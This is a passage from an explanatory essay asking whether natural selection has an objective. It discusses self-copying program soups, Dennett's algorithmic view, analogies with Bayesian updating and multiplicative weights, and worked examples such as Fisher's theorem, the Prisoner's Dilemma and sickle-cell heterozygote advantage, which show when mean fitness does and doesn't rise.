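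In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs came to dominate the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this mainly by compressing the contents of the soup, since a file full of copies takes up much less space than a file of random bytes. They then varied the conditions to find out where the copiers came from:

- When they stopped after 128 rounds, only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover, so successful copiers were rarely present at the start.
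- When they removed mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings, about half the runs still showed one within 16,000 rounds.
- When they planted a hand-written copier, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. Other programs can overwrite a lone copier before it spreads.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no copiers arose even after billions of executions, although planted copiers often took over. The shortest copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, far longer than the first ones to emerge in the other languages.

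A follow-up from the same Google team has since weakened the conclusion about origins. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs for self-copying, so they could separate a copier's first appearance from its takeover. In a variant of the same system, the first copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs. Generating strings from uniformly random bytes took about 29 million, but this fell to about 450,000 when each byte had an even chance of being an instruction, and to 94,000 after a small further adjustment. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier. A takeover still requires it, because a copier that never interacts with another program has nothing to copy itself onto.

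The detector gives each program a score from 0 to 64 for how reliably it copies itself. In the random search, the researchers used this score to decide when to stop. In the soup, they only recorded it, and a copier would spread just as well if they switched the detector off. The researchers were looking for copiers, and they chose the language and the pairing rule, but no measure of success affects what happens in the soup.

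### Whether the environment does the scoring

Someone might object that the environment is a scoring function for wild organisms, since cold, hunger and predators test wolves just as the program tests strings. Researchers in the field encourage this comparison. Eiben (2002), in *The most powerful computing in the universe?*, matches the environment to the problem, the individual to the candidate solution, and fitness to the quality of the solution.

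Much of the objection is right. The environment helps determine which types spread, and changing it can change the outcome, as Spiegelman's RNA and Avida's rewards show. If each type's fitness is constant, a biologist can also write a function that gives the fitness of every type. Otwinowski and LaMont do this by replacing fitness in the replicator equation with an objective function. A programmer could use such a function to score simulated wolves and reproduce the expected course of selection among real ones.

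But the existence of such a function doesn't show that anything in nature uses it as the program uses its score. The score in a genetic algorithm affects copying only because another part of the program reads it. A programmer could keep the scoring function and reverse its effect, giving the lowest scores the best chance of being copied. Nobody could make the less fit types of wolf leave more cubs on average without changing their fitness, because being fitter means leaving more cubs on average. A new environment changes how many cubs each type leaves, and fitness changes with it, but reproduction doesn't depend on a separate score.

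Some parts of nature contain something closer to a score. A peahen compares several peacocks and mates with one, so her judgement of their displays affects which males reproduce. But she judges displays rather than fitness, and a male with a splendid tail may still starve before the breeding season. Most causes of survival and death involve no judgement. They affect which organisms reproduce without scoring them, just as a hillside affects where a ball rolls without scoring its position. Natural selection might still count as some other kind of algorithm, but the environment doesn't supply it with an objective function the way a programmer supplies one to a genetic algorithm.

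## Is natural selection an algorithm?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithm, although nobody wrote it. According to Johnston's *Music of Evolution*, Dennett uses the word to mean a formal process that logically must produce a particular result every time it runs.

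### Dennett's case

Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, lists the three features that Dennett ascribes to algorithms: substrate neutrality, underlying mindlessness and guaranteed results.

*Substrate neutrality* means that an algorithm works the same way whatever material it runs on. Long division gives the same answer in pencil and in chalk, and selection works on RNA, bacteria and computer programs. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) extends the idea, arguing that some long-lived clonal organisms adapt without populations or reproduction, and that Lewontin's conditions are only one way to produce selection.

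*Underlying mindlessness* means that each step is simple enough for an idiot or a cogwheel to carry out, according to a review of Dennett's book in The New York Review of Books. Philosophy News objects that a simple step might still require intention. For example, a clerk adding up a long column of figures has to intend to finish it. But a wolf that starves contributes to selection whether or not anyone intends it to.

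*Is neo-Darwinian synthesis intuitive* (2013) recounts how Dennett illustrates *guaranteed results* by comparing natural selection to a tennis tournament. If 1,024 players enter a knockout tournament, one of them will win ten matches in a row. If they toss coins instead of playing tennis, someone is still certain to win ten tosses in a row, even though nobody has any skill at it.

Dennett also holds that an algorithm need not have a purpose, although many definitions require one. *The Algorithm of Evolution* quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who defined an algorithm as a set of operations "for solving a specific type of problem". But the instruction to multiply a number by seven, reverse its digits and then do both again always turns 12 into 633, and it solves no problem. Dennett can therefore say that an algorithm produced human beings without saying that its purpose was to produce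 them. So even if he is right that natural selection is an algorithm, it doesn't follow that evolution has an objective.

### What selection guarantees

According to Miłkowski, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1997 that running an algorithm of selection would never reproduce the history of life, because meteors and other accidents also shaped it. Dennett allows an algorithm to include random steps, so he can accept that its results are unpredictable. Miłkowski adds that we can treat accidents as inputs to the algorithm. Long division is an algorithm even though it gives different answers for different numbers.

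These replies leave it unclear which result selection is supposed to guarantee. It doesn't guarantee that the fitter type takes over, since most new mutations with a small advantage die out by chance. Fitter types are guaranteed to leave more descendants on average, but only because fitness is defined that way.

Other critics, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, complained that on Dennett's account every natural process would be an algorithm. Miłkowski's example is a can opener, which has all three of Dennett's features because it may run by hand or by motor, requires little thought, and reliably opens the can. Yet we don't learn much about can openers by calling them algorithmic.

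### Executing, describing and simulating

Part of the dispute comes from confusing three claims about a process: that it executes an algorithm, that an algorithm describes it, and that a computer can simulate it.

Suppose a cup of tea at 80 degrees stands in a room at 20 degrees, and each minute it loses a tenth of the difference. An algorithm describes its temperature from one minute to the next: subtract 20, multiply by 0.9 and add 20 back. The tea will be at 74 degrees after one minute and 68.6 after two. A laptop can simulate the cooling by executing this algorithm. The laptop has internal states that stand for the numbers, and those states cause the next ones. The tea has no such states and cools because its molecules pass energy to the cup and the air.

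Miłkowski sets several conditions for a process to count as computing. We must be able to write out the code, and the system's physical states must cause one another in the order the code specifies. The system must have boundaries and outputs that we can identify without assuming that it computes. The computational description must also explain or predict something that the ordinary physical description doesn't. A can opener fails this last condition because it opens cans without processing information about them.

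He then tries to write the code for natural selection. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms call a function that evaluates the candidates, but nature has no numerical record of fitness for it to return. If we replace the function call with "select naturally in the environment", the program only restates what biologists already knew. Code for a particular case, such as bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, might predict which mutants survive, but running it produces a description of resistant bacteria, not actual bacteria.

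Miłkowski admits he can't prove that natural selection doesn't execute an algorithm, because there is no general way to show that an algorithm for something doesn't exist. The only way to prove Dennett right would be to produce one. Until someone does, we have good reason to say that algorithms can describe and simulate natural selection, but little reason to say that natural selection executes one.

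Some equations for natural selection match equations for learning, which might seem to show that evolution is a kind of learner with something to learn.

### Selection and Bayesian updating

Bayes's rule is a formula for revising the probabilities of hypotheses in light of new evidence. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by its likelihood and divided by the average likelihood of all the hypotheses. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches the parts of this formula to those of the discrete replicator equation.

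| Selection | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|
| xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄ | P(Hᵢ given E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E given Hᵢ) / P(E) |
| xᵢ, the old share of type *i* | P(Hᵢ), the old probability of hypothesis *i* |
| fᵢ, the fitness of type *i* | P(E given Hᵢ), the likelihood of hypothesis *i* |
| f̄, the mean fitness | P(E), the average likelihood |
| xᵢ′, the new share | P(Hᵢ given E), the new probability |

Suppose someone draws marbles from one of two bags, putting each marble back before drawing the next. Three in ten marbles in the first bag are red, and four in ten in the second. An onlooker initially considers both bags equally probable. If the first marble is red, the probability that the marbles come from the second bag rises to 57.1 per cent. After seven red marbles in a row, it is 88.2 per cent. These figures match the faster type's shares in the earlier table, where the fitnesses were 3 and 4.

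A fitness of 4 can't be a probability, so *Redefining Fitness* (2025) treats fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment. This factor is the same for every type, so it cancels out when we divide each type's fitness by the mean.

Sometimes the types resemble hypotheses. Suppose every plant in a field makes ten seeds, some of which survive only in wet years and the rest only in dry ones. One type makes eight wet-year seeds and two dry-year seeds, while another makes five of each. After a wet year, their fitnesses are 8 and 5, as if they were hypotheses that assigned probabilities of 80 and 50 per cent to wet weather. If four years in five are wet, the first type will eventually dominate, and a biologist could then learn something about the climate by counting the two kinds of seed.

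However, Bayesian updating is only a special case of the replicator equation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) points out that a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on the probabilities of the others. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment.

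Natural selection has the same form as Bayes's rule, but this doesn't show that evolution has an objective, because the rule itself has none. An onlooker who uses the rule to infer which bag the marbles came from probably wants to know the answer, but the formula contains only probabilities and would give the same numbers if she didn't care.

### Genes and multiplicative weights

The *multiplicative weights update* is a method for making repeated choices. Suppose a commuter picks the bus or the train at random each morning, starting with a probability of 50 per cent for each. In the evening she finds out how both services ran and scores each from −1 for terrible to 1 for excellent. She then multiplies each probability by 1 + 0.1 × the score, and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent. If the bus scores 1 and the train scores −1, the probabilities become 55 and 45 per cent.

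The 0.1 in this rule is the *learning rate*, and a higher rate would make her react more strongly to each day. The method is popular because it limits her *regret*, how much worse she does than if she had always taken whichever service turned out better overall. Over 1,000 days, a standard bound limits her average expected regret to about 0.11 points a day, however unpredictably the services run.

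Meir and Parkes (2015) explain in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* that asexual selection follows the same rule with a single decision-maker. As the learning rate grows without limit, the 1 in the rule becomes negligible, and the rule multiplies each option's probability by its score. *Making the most of potential* shows that this version is exactly the discrete replicator equation.

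Sexual reproduction is harder to match to an algorithm because it keeps breaking up combinations of alleles. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) found a match under *weak selection*, where all fitnesses are close to 1. They treated each gene as a player in a game and its alleles as the player's options. An allele's share in the population is the probability that the gene "plays" it. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the combination they produce.

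Suppose two genes, A and B, have two alleles each, with these fitnesses:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If A1 and B1 each have a share of 20 per cent, and the alleles combine at random, then A1 usually occurs with B2. Its average fitness is 0.2 × 1.02 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 1.004, while that of A2 is 1.008. A1 therefore becomes slightly rarer, even though it belongs to the best combination. Without sex, A1B1 would be inherited intact and eventually take over. In an earlier paper, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), the same researchers call an allele's average fitness its "mixability" and show that each allele's share changes by the multiplicative weights rule, with the strength of selection as the learning rate.

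Under this rule, the shares of a gene's alleles in each generation also maximise the sum of two quantities. The first is the average of the alleles' total payoffs so far, weighted by their shares. It is greatest when the allele with the highest total makes up the whole population. The second is the *entropy* of the shares divided by the strength of selection. Entropy measures diversity and is greatest when all the alleles are equally common.

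Suppose the strength of selection is 0.01, and one of two initially equal alleles has built up a total payoff of 100 while the other has a total of 0. The sum would be 100 if the successful allele made up the whole population, and about 119 if the two alleles were evenly split. It peaks at about 131 when the successful allele has a share of 73 per cent, which is roughly the share the rule gives it.

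The researchers sometimes go further than this. The 2012 paper claims that "Evolution *is* multiplicative updates". In *When genes play games* (2014), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, co-author Christos Papadimitriou said "nature uses this algorithm in evolution". Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported his belief, which he hadn't proved, that sex exists partly to carry out the algorithm.

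Meir and Parkes found that the match holds for selection of any strength, provided that the rule takes account of which alleles tend to occur together. But it covers only the share of each allele, not the shares of combinations of alleles. If genes followed the rule independently for many generations, they could end up in a quite different state from a real population that started out the same.

Meir and Parkes also warn against reading the result as a guarantee of high fitness. In the example above, A2 and B2 will spread until every organism has both, with a fitness of 1.01. Changing the allele of either gene alone would then not raise fitness, so no further regret accumulates for either gene, even though A1B1 would have a fitness of 1.02. In their simulations with random fitness tables, most populations failed to reach the best combination.

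The sum that the rule maximises is a mathematical summary of where repeated multiplication leads. It isn't an objective like the gardener's area, because her program used the area to choose its next move, whereas natural selection doesn't use a running total of past payoffs to set the genes' shares. The sum also changes every generation, since each generation adds new payoffs to the totals.

### Evolution as restricted learning

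In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) uses machine learning theory to ask which mechanisms could evolve in a realistic time. Suppose a bacterium can sense 20 conditions, such as warmth or the presence of sugar, and has a rule for when to make a certain protein. Valiant assumes an *ideal function* that gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The *performance* of the bacterium's rule is the fraction of situations in which it agrees with the ideal function, minus the fraction in which it disagrees.

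In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the rule, and each variant meets a limited sample of situations. If any variants perform clearly better, one of them replaces the current rule. Otherwise, the next rule performs about as well as the current one. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions *evolvable* if this process can get close to every function in the class, from any starting point, without needing an enormous population or number of generations.

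Suppose it is best to make the protein only when both sugar and warmth are present, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. A bacterium that always makes the protein is right a quarter of the time, so its performance (the fraction right minus the fraction wrong) is −0.5. A mutation that makes production depend on sugar raises this to 0.5, and another that adds warmth raises it to 1. Valiant proves that rules requiring every condition in a set are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

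Now suppose it is best to make the protein when an odd number of ten particular conditions are present. A rule that tracks nine of the ten is right exactly half the time, and so is a rule that tracks ten irrelevant conditions. Both have a performance of zero, so selection can't favour the nearly correct one. With 20 conditions there are about a million possible sets, and each further condition doubles the number. Valiant shows that rules of this kind aren't evolvable.

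In Valiant's model, evolution responds only to a variant's total performance, whereas learning algorithms can examine individual examples. Everything evolvable is therefore learnable, but learning algorithms can also efficiently find some rules that evolution cannot. Feldman and Valiant describe the idea that evolution is nothing more than a constrained form of learning as apparently radical.

This comparison comes closer than the other two to giving evolution an objective, because the model has a target. But Valiant assumes the target and doesn't derive it from natural selection. A real bacterium uses energy to make the protein, which sometimes helps it survive, and the ideal function is a biologist's summary of this trade-off. No single ideal function is enough if the best response depends on what other bacteria are doing. Valiant suggests that evolution goes through many stages, each with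 its own target, which depends on the environment and on what has already evolved. He proves theorems about which targets selection could reach if the environment consistently favoured them.

### Replacing evolution with a better method

People who work on machine learning sometimes dismiss evolution as a slow, crude algorithm. An engineer whose genetic algorithm is too slow for designing antennas can often switch to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a design in the direction that most reduces its error. She can find out which method is better because she can use the same measure of signal quality for both.

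Nobody can replace natural selection in wolves with a faster way of doing the same thing. Suppose conservationists used a computer to design wolf embryos, and changed the species more in ten years than selection had in ten thousand. The new wolves would still survive and breed at different rates, and if those differences were heritable, selection would continue alongside the design process, which would serve the conservationists' own objective. They could stop selection by removing one of its conditions, for instance by replacing every wolf with exactly one clone, but that wouldn't do what selection did.

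Selection could be an algorithm even if it is difficult to replace. A chip can execute a program that is permanently built into it and impossible to replace. The more important difference is that the engineer can compare her two methods only because she has an objective independent of both. Similarly, calling evolution slow or inefficient because it took four billion years to produce an intelligent species assumes that producing one was its task.

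Natural selection is "algorithm-free" in the sense that there is no procedure separate from the organisms and what happens to them. A genetic algorithm has code that selects the parents, but which wolves become parents depends only on their legs, their prey, the weather and each other.

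## Does selection increase average fitness?

Selection could raise mean fitness without anything calculating it, just as gravity takes a slowly rolling ball downhill. Selection does raise it when each type's fitness is fixed, and in a few other cases. In many others, mean fitness stays level, goes up and down, or falls until the population dies out.

### Fixed fitnesses

If the fitnesses are constant, mean fitness can change only because the shares do, and the replicator equation gives the rate at which each share changes. Therefore

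df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ × dxᵢ/dt = Σ fᵢ xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢ fᵢ² − f̄²

The last expression is the average of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the average fitness. This is the *variance* of fitness, which measures how widely fitness differs within the population:

df̄/dt = Var(f)

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising only when every type still present has the same fitness.

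In the discrete version, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If types with fitnesses of 3 and 4 have equal shares, the mean is 3.5. Each type differs from it by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, and the mean should rise by 0.25 ÷ 3.5 = 0.071, to 3.571. Counting offspring gives the same answer. One individual of each type would together leave three offspring with fitness 3 and four with fitness 4, for an average of (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) ÷ 7 = 3.571.

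No individual has become fitter than its parent. The mean has risen only because the faster type now makes up more of the population. The rise also reduces the variance that drives it. After seven generations the variance is down to 0.10, and it approaches zero as the mean approaches 4. Since selection adds no new types, the mean can't rise above the fitness of the best type already present.

Mean fitness also always rises in some cases where fitness depends on each type's share of the population. Bratus and colleagues give the condition that the table of fitnesses is symmetric, meaning that type *i* gains as much from meeting type *j* as *j* gains from meeting *i*. Alleles at a single place in the genome satisfy this condition when genotype fitnesses are fixed and mating is random, because two paired alleles form one genotype and so get the same fitness from the pairing. Dawson (2017), in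 *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, proves that mean fitness then rises at a rate equal to twice the variance of the alleles' average fitnesses. The factor is two because each genotype contains two alleles, and the shares of both are changing.

Even if mean fitness always rises, it may not reach the highest possible value. Bratus and colleagues describe a model in which each type's fitness is a constant times its own share of the population. Suppose the constants are 3 and 1, and the first type starts with a 20 per cent share. Its fitness is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the other type's is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the second type takes over. Mean fitness rises from 0.76 to 1, but it would have reached 3 if the first type had started with a share above 25 per cent.

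### Heterozygote advantage

Even when mean fitness does reach its maximum, the fittest genotype may remain in a minority. The usual example is sickle-cell disease. People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele, S, have severe anaemia. *Heterozygotes*, who have two different alleles (here S and the ordinary allele, A), are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria. People with two copies of A lack this protection. Suppose the fitnesses in a place with a lot of malaria are as follows.

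| Genotype | Fitness | Share of births at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 79.0% |
| AS | 1.0 | 19.8% |
| SS | 0.2 | 1.2% |

While S is rare, nearly all its bearers are heterozygotes, so its average fitness is close to 1 and it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies. The two alleles have the same average fitness when S makes up one ninth of the total:

A: 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 1.0 = 0.911

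S: 8/9 × 1.0 + 1/9 × 0.2 = 0.911

The shares then stop changing. Mean fitness is 0.911, the highest value that any mixture of the two alleles can give under random mating, even though four fifths of the population don't have the best genotype.

The fittest genotype, AS, can't take over because it doesn't breed true. If everyone were AS, mean fitness would be 1. But on average a quarter of their children would be AA, half AS and a quarter SS, so mean fitness would fall to 0.225 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.775 in one generation. Selection wouldn't cause this fall, because all the parents would have the same fitness. Dawson's result doesn't cover it because it assumes that genotypes already occur in the proportions that random mating produces. From then on, selection would raise the mean from 0.775 to 0.911.

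### Steepest ascent

The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that selection increases mean fitness as fast as possible, which is known as *Kimura's maximum principle*. To make this precise, we must limit how far each type's share of the population can move. Otherwise, the fastest change would be for the fittest type to replace all the others at once.

If the limit on change is a fixed distance on an ordinary graph of the shares, selection doesn't raise mean fitness as fast as possible. Suppose types with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 50, 49 and 1 per cent. The fastest way to raise the mean within that limit is to move share directly from the worst type to the best and leave the middle one unchanged. Under the replicator equation, however, the shares change at rates of −0.255, +0.240 and +0.015. Nearly everything the worst type loses goes to the second-best type, because the best type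 is too rare to grow much in absolute terms. Mean fitness rises at a rate of 0.27, when a move of the same length on the graph could have raised it by 0.50.

Bratus and colleagues explain that the principle becomes an exact theorem under a different measure of distance, which the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani introduced. If each share changes by a small amount uᵢ, the squared length of the change is

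Σ uᵢ² / xᵢ

By this measure, adding one percentage point to a type's share is about seven times as long a step when the share is 1 per cent as when it is 50 per cent.

We can now find the change of a given length that raises mean fitness most. With constant fitnesses, the gain is Σ fᵢuᵢ. Using Lagrange multipliers to maximise it, we find that uᵢ/xᵢ must be proportional to fᵢ minus some constant. The changes must add up to zero, so the constant is f̄. The best uᵢ is therefore proportional to xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the direction of change given by the replicator equation.

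Dawson proves the same result for symmetric fitness tables. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) seems to extend it to all cases where fitness depends linearly on the shares, but the result can fail without symmetry, as the Prisoner's Dilemma below shows.

The measure of distance that makes the theorem true has other uses, so choosing it is not arbitrary. Statisticians use it to describe how easily a random sample can distinguish one set of shares from another, and Otwinowski and LaMont point out that some optimisation programs follow the same path, which their designers call the *natural gradient*. It also suits copying, in which a type can grow only from its existing numbers. But Kimura's principle then means only that selection raises mean fitness as fast as possible by a standard that already counts growth from small numbers as difficult.

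### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with 3 points each for two cooperators, 1 each for two defectors, and 5 and 0 for a defector and a cooperator who meet. Suppose that individuals in a large population meet at random, that their points are their fitness, and that offspring behave like their parents. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is 3x and a defector's is 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors are ahead by 1 + x whatever the value of *x*, so they always spread. Mean fitness is

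f̄ = x × 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

| Share of cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 (a lone mutant) | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0.0 (a lone mutant) | 1.0 | 1.00 |

In a population that starts with mostly cooperators and a few defectors, selection lowers mean fitness from almost 3 to 1, without any mutation, migration or chance effects.

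The variance formula fails here because it assumed that fitnesses are constant. When they change, the formula needs another term:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ xᵢ × dfᵢ/dt

When cooperators and defectors are equally common, the variance in fitness is 0.56. Defectors are fitter, so replacing cooperators with defectors raises mean fitness at a rate equal to this variance. But everyone also meets fewer cooperators as a result, which lowers mean fitness at a rate of 1.31. Overall, mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.75.

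Birch concludes from over 50 years of research that mean fitness doesn't reliably increase under frequency-dependent selection and is rarely at a maximum when the population settles. In some models, a population settles at a fitness *minimum*, where mutants with slightly higher or lower values of a trait do better, and then splits into groups that evolve in different directions.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

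In 1930, R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

The variance he meant was the *additive* genetic variance. To find it, we plot each genotype's fitness against its number of copies of some allele, then draw the best-fitting straight line, weighting each genotype by its frequency. The additive variance is the variance, across the population, of the fitnesses given by that line. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives an example in which individuals with zero, one and two copies have fitnesses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and make up 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the population. These points lie exactly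 on a line, so all the variance, 0.0056, is additive. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 0.98 gives a predicted gain of 0.0057. Under random mating, the mean does rise from 0.98 to 0.9857.

In the sickle-cell example, both alleles have the same average fitness at equilibrium, so the best-fitting line is flat. The additive variance is therefore zero, even though the genotypes differ greatly in fitness, and the theorem correctly predicts no gain in the population's average fitness.

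For decades, biologists took the theorem to be about the total change in mean fitness. Read this way, it supported the geneticist Sewall Wright's picture of evolution as a climb across an *adaptive landscape*, in which height represents mean fitness and populations move towards the peaks. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that this reading is false in general. Drozhzhin, Yakushkina and Bratus (2019), in *Fitness Optimization and Evolution of Permanent Replicator Systems*, accept it mathematically only when interactions are symmetric, and regard such cases as more exceptional than realistic. According to Birch, Fisher himself strongly opposed Wright's interpretation, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

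In 1972, George Price proposed an interpretation that made sense of this, and Warren Ewens brought it to wider attention in 1989. On this reading, the theorem is exact but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. We calculate that part by letting the allele frequencies change while holding each allele's average effect on fitness at its starting value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at equal shares, this gives the gain of 0.56 and leaves out the loss of 1.31.

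Price and Ewens doubted that a theorem about this partial change had much biological importance, but Grafen considers it the central result of evolutionary biology. He divides the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next into three components.

- The **additive genetic** component comes from changes in allele frequencies. It is the one in Fisher's theorem, and it is never negative.
- The **non-additive genetic** component comes from the way alleles combine into genotypes. The fall from 1 to 0.775 in the children of heterozygotes is an example.
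- The **phenotype-genotype link** component comes from changes in the fitness of the genotypes themselves, as when defectors become more common.

Grafen argues that only the additive genetic component is due to selection. He excludes the non-additive component because it can appear when all genotypes have equal fitness, whereas the additive component is then always zero. If plants fertilise themselves, for instance, the share of heterozygotes halves each generation, which can change the population's average height without any selection. He excludes changes in the genotypes' fitnesses because they happen after selection has acted, and Darwin's central point was that selection works without foresight. He also values the theorem for its underlying definition of fitness, which specifies how to combine survival and fertility into one measure when individuals of different ages live together.

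Birch objects that selection often causes the changes that the theorem leaves out. The Prisoner's Dilemma supports him, since selection made defectors more common, and their spread alone lowered everyone's payoffs. Samir Okasha suggests, as a compromise, treating the partial change as what selection would do in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act without changing this environment. He finds more merit in Ewens's suggestion that the partial change is the part we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

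Much of this dispute is about what to attribute to selection, since Grafen and Birch could agree on every number in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Grafen's view explains well why defectors spread even though they lower average fitness, because selection acts on differences that exist now. But the theorem gives the sign of only one part of the total change in average fitness. Grafen expects changes in the genotypes' fitnesses to be negative more often than positive, so his defence gives no reason to expect average fitness to rise.

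### Trees, toxins and cycles

A field of bushes can evolve into a forest even though the forest produces fewer seeds. Suppose a plant can grow a trunk, which takes energy but lets it shade its neighbours. The numbers of seeds per plant might be as follows.

| | Neighbours are bushes | Neighbours are trees |
|---|---|---|
| Bush | 10 | 5 |
| Tree | 11 | 7 |

A tree produces more seeds than a bush whatever its neighbours are, so trees spread. Once trees have replaced all the bushes, each plant produces 7 seeds instead of 10, because it uses resources to grow a trunk but gets no more light than the bushes did.

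Whether mean fitness has fallen in this case depends on how we measure it. If the field has room for a fixed number of plants, each plant leaves one successor on average, both before and after the change. In any asexual population of constant size, individuals average one surviving offspring per generation, however much selection takes place. Mean relative fitness is always 1 by definition. Someone who claims that selection increases mean fitness must therefore mean absolute fitness, but mean absolute fitness cannot rise for long in a population that has filled its habitat.

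Types can also spread by harming others. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* release toxins that kill other strains but not their own. Suppose ordinary bacteria grow at a rate of 1 per hour without the toxin, and this rate falls by 1.5 times the toxin producers' share of the population. Making the toxin slows the producers' own growth to 0.8 per hour. If producers start at less than 13 per cent of the population, ordinary bacteria still grow faster and the producers die out. If they start at 20 per cent, ordinary bacteria grow at only 0.7 per hour at first, and the producers take over. Mean fitness initially falls from 0.72 to about 0.52, because more toxin harms the many ordinary bacteria that remain. It then rises to 0.8 as they disappear, but stays below the 1 it would have been without the producers.

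A third strain can turn this takeover into a cycle. Suppose it resists the toxin without making any, and grows at 0.9 per hour. It outgrows the producers, but once they are rare, the ordinary bacteria outgrow it because resistance slows its growth. The producers can then spread again if enough of them remain. As in rock-paper-scissors, each strain beats one of the others and loses to the third.

In a simplified version, each type's fitness is 1, plus the share of the type it beats, minus the share of the type that beats it. If rock, paper and scissors have shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, their fitnesses are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.48 + 0.45 + 0.07 = 1. The variance is 0.108, so the formula for fixed fitnesses would predict a steady rise in the mean. But every gain from a win is matched by another type's loss, so the mean is 1 whatever the shares are. Paper spreads at the expense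 of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors. The replicator equation keeps the product of the three shares constant (here 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018), so the population keeps repeating the same cycle.

Cooperation can have similar results. In a *hypercycle*, which Eigen and Schuster proposed as a stage in the origin of life, several kinds of molecule form a ring in which each helps the next copy itself. Bratus and colleagues analyse a ring of three with helping rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The three kinds' shares of the population always settle at about 33, 28 and 39 per cent, where mean fitness is 0.098. Mean fitness would be highest, at 0.101, with shares of 27, 38 and 35 per cent. A population that started with those shares would move away from them, and its mean fitness would fall to 0.098.

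Drozhzhin and colleagues note that with five or more kinds of molecule, the shares approach a permanent cycle instead of settling. In their simulations, mean fitness climbs as the helping rates slowly change, because they programmed each step to make the change in rates that raises mean fitness most. They adopted this kind of optimisation as a hypothesis, so the climb isn't independent evidence that evolution works this way.

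### Recombination and biased inheritance

Sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness even if the fitness of every genotype is fixed. Take an organism that carries one copy of each gene, as some yeasts do for most of their lives. Suppose that allele A works well with B, and *a* with *b*, while mismatched pairs work badly:

| | B | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If half the population is AB and half is *ab*, mean fitness is 1.05. Selection alone would raise it slightly by making AB more common. But AB individuals often mate with *ab* individuals, and if the two genes are on different chromosomes, about a quarter of all offspring inherit a mismatched pair. Mean fitness drops to 0.92 in the next generation, then to 0.88 and 0.87 in the two after that. It then starts to recover and eventually reaches 1.1 as AB takes over.

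Other two-gene models have no such recovery. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. Dawson describes a proof by the mathematician Ethan Akin that selection and recombination on two genes can produce endless cycles. Birch explains that selection on an allele depends on whether its current bearers are fitter than average, not on how the allele will perform in the new combinations their offspring inherit.

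Some genes spread by breaking the usual rules of inheritance. A heterozygote normally passes each of its two alleles to half its offspring. Suppose that an allele D is passed to 90 per cent of a heterozygote's offspring, has no other effect in a single copy, and halves the fitness of anyone with two copies. While D is rare, nearly all its bearers are heterozygotes, and each passes on 1.8 times as many copies of D as it would of an ordinary allele. D spreads until everyone has two copies, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.5. The D allele itself has a higher fitness than its rival throughout, although it never makes any individual fitter.

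Real examples include the *t haplotypes* of house mice, stretches of chromosome that a male with one copy can pass to 90 per cent or more of his offspring. They don't take over completely, because mice with two copies usually die as embryos or grow into sterile males. Fisher's theorem also doesn't cover such genes because, as Grafen notes, it assumes that all alleles obey Mendel's rules.

### Extinction and changing environments

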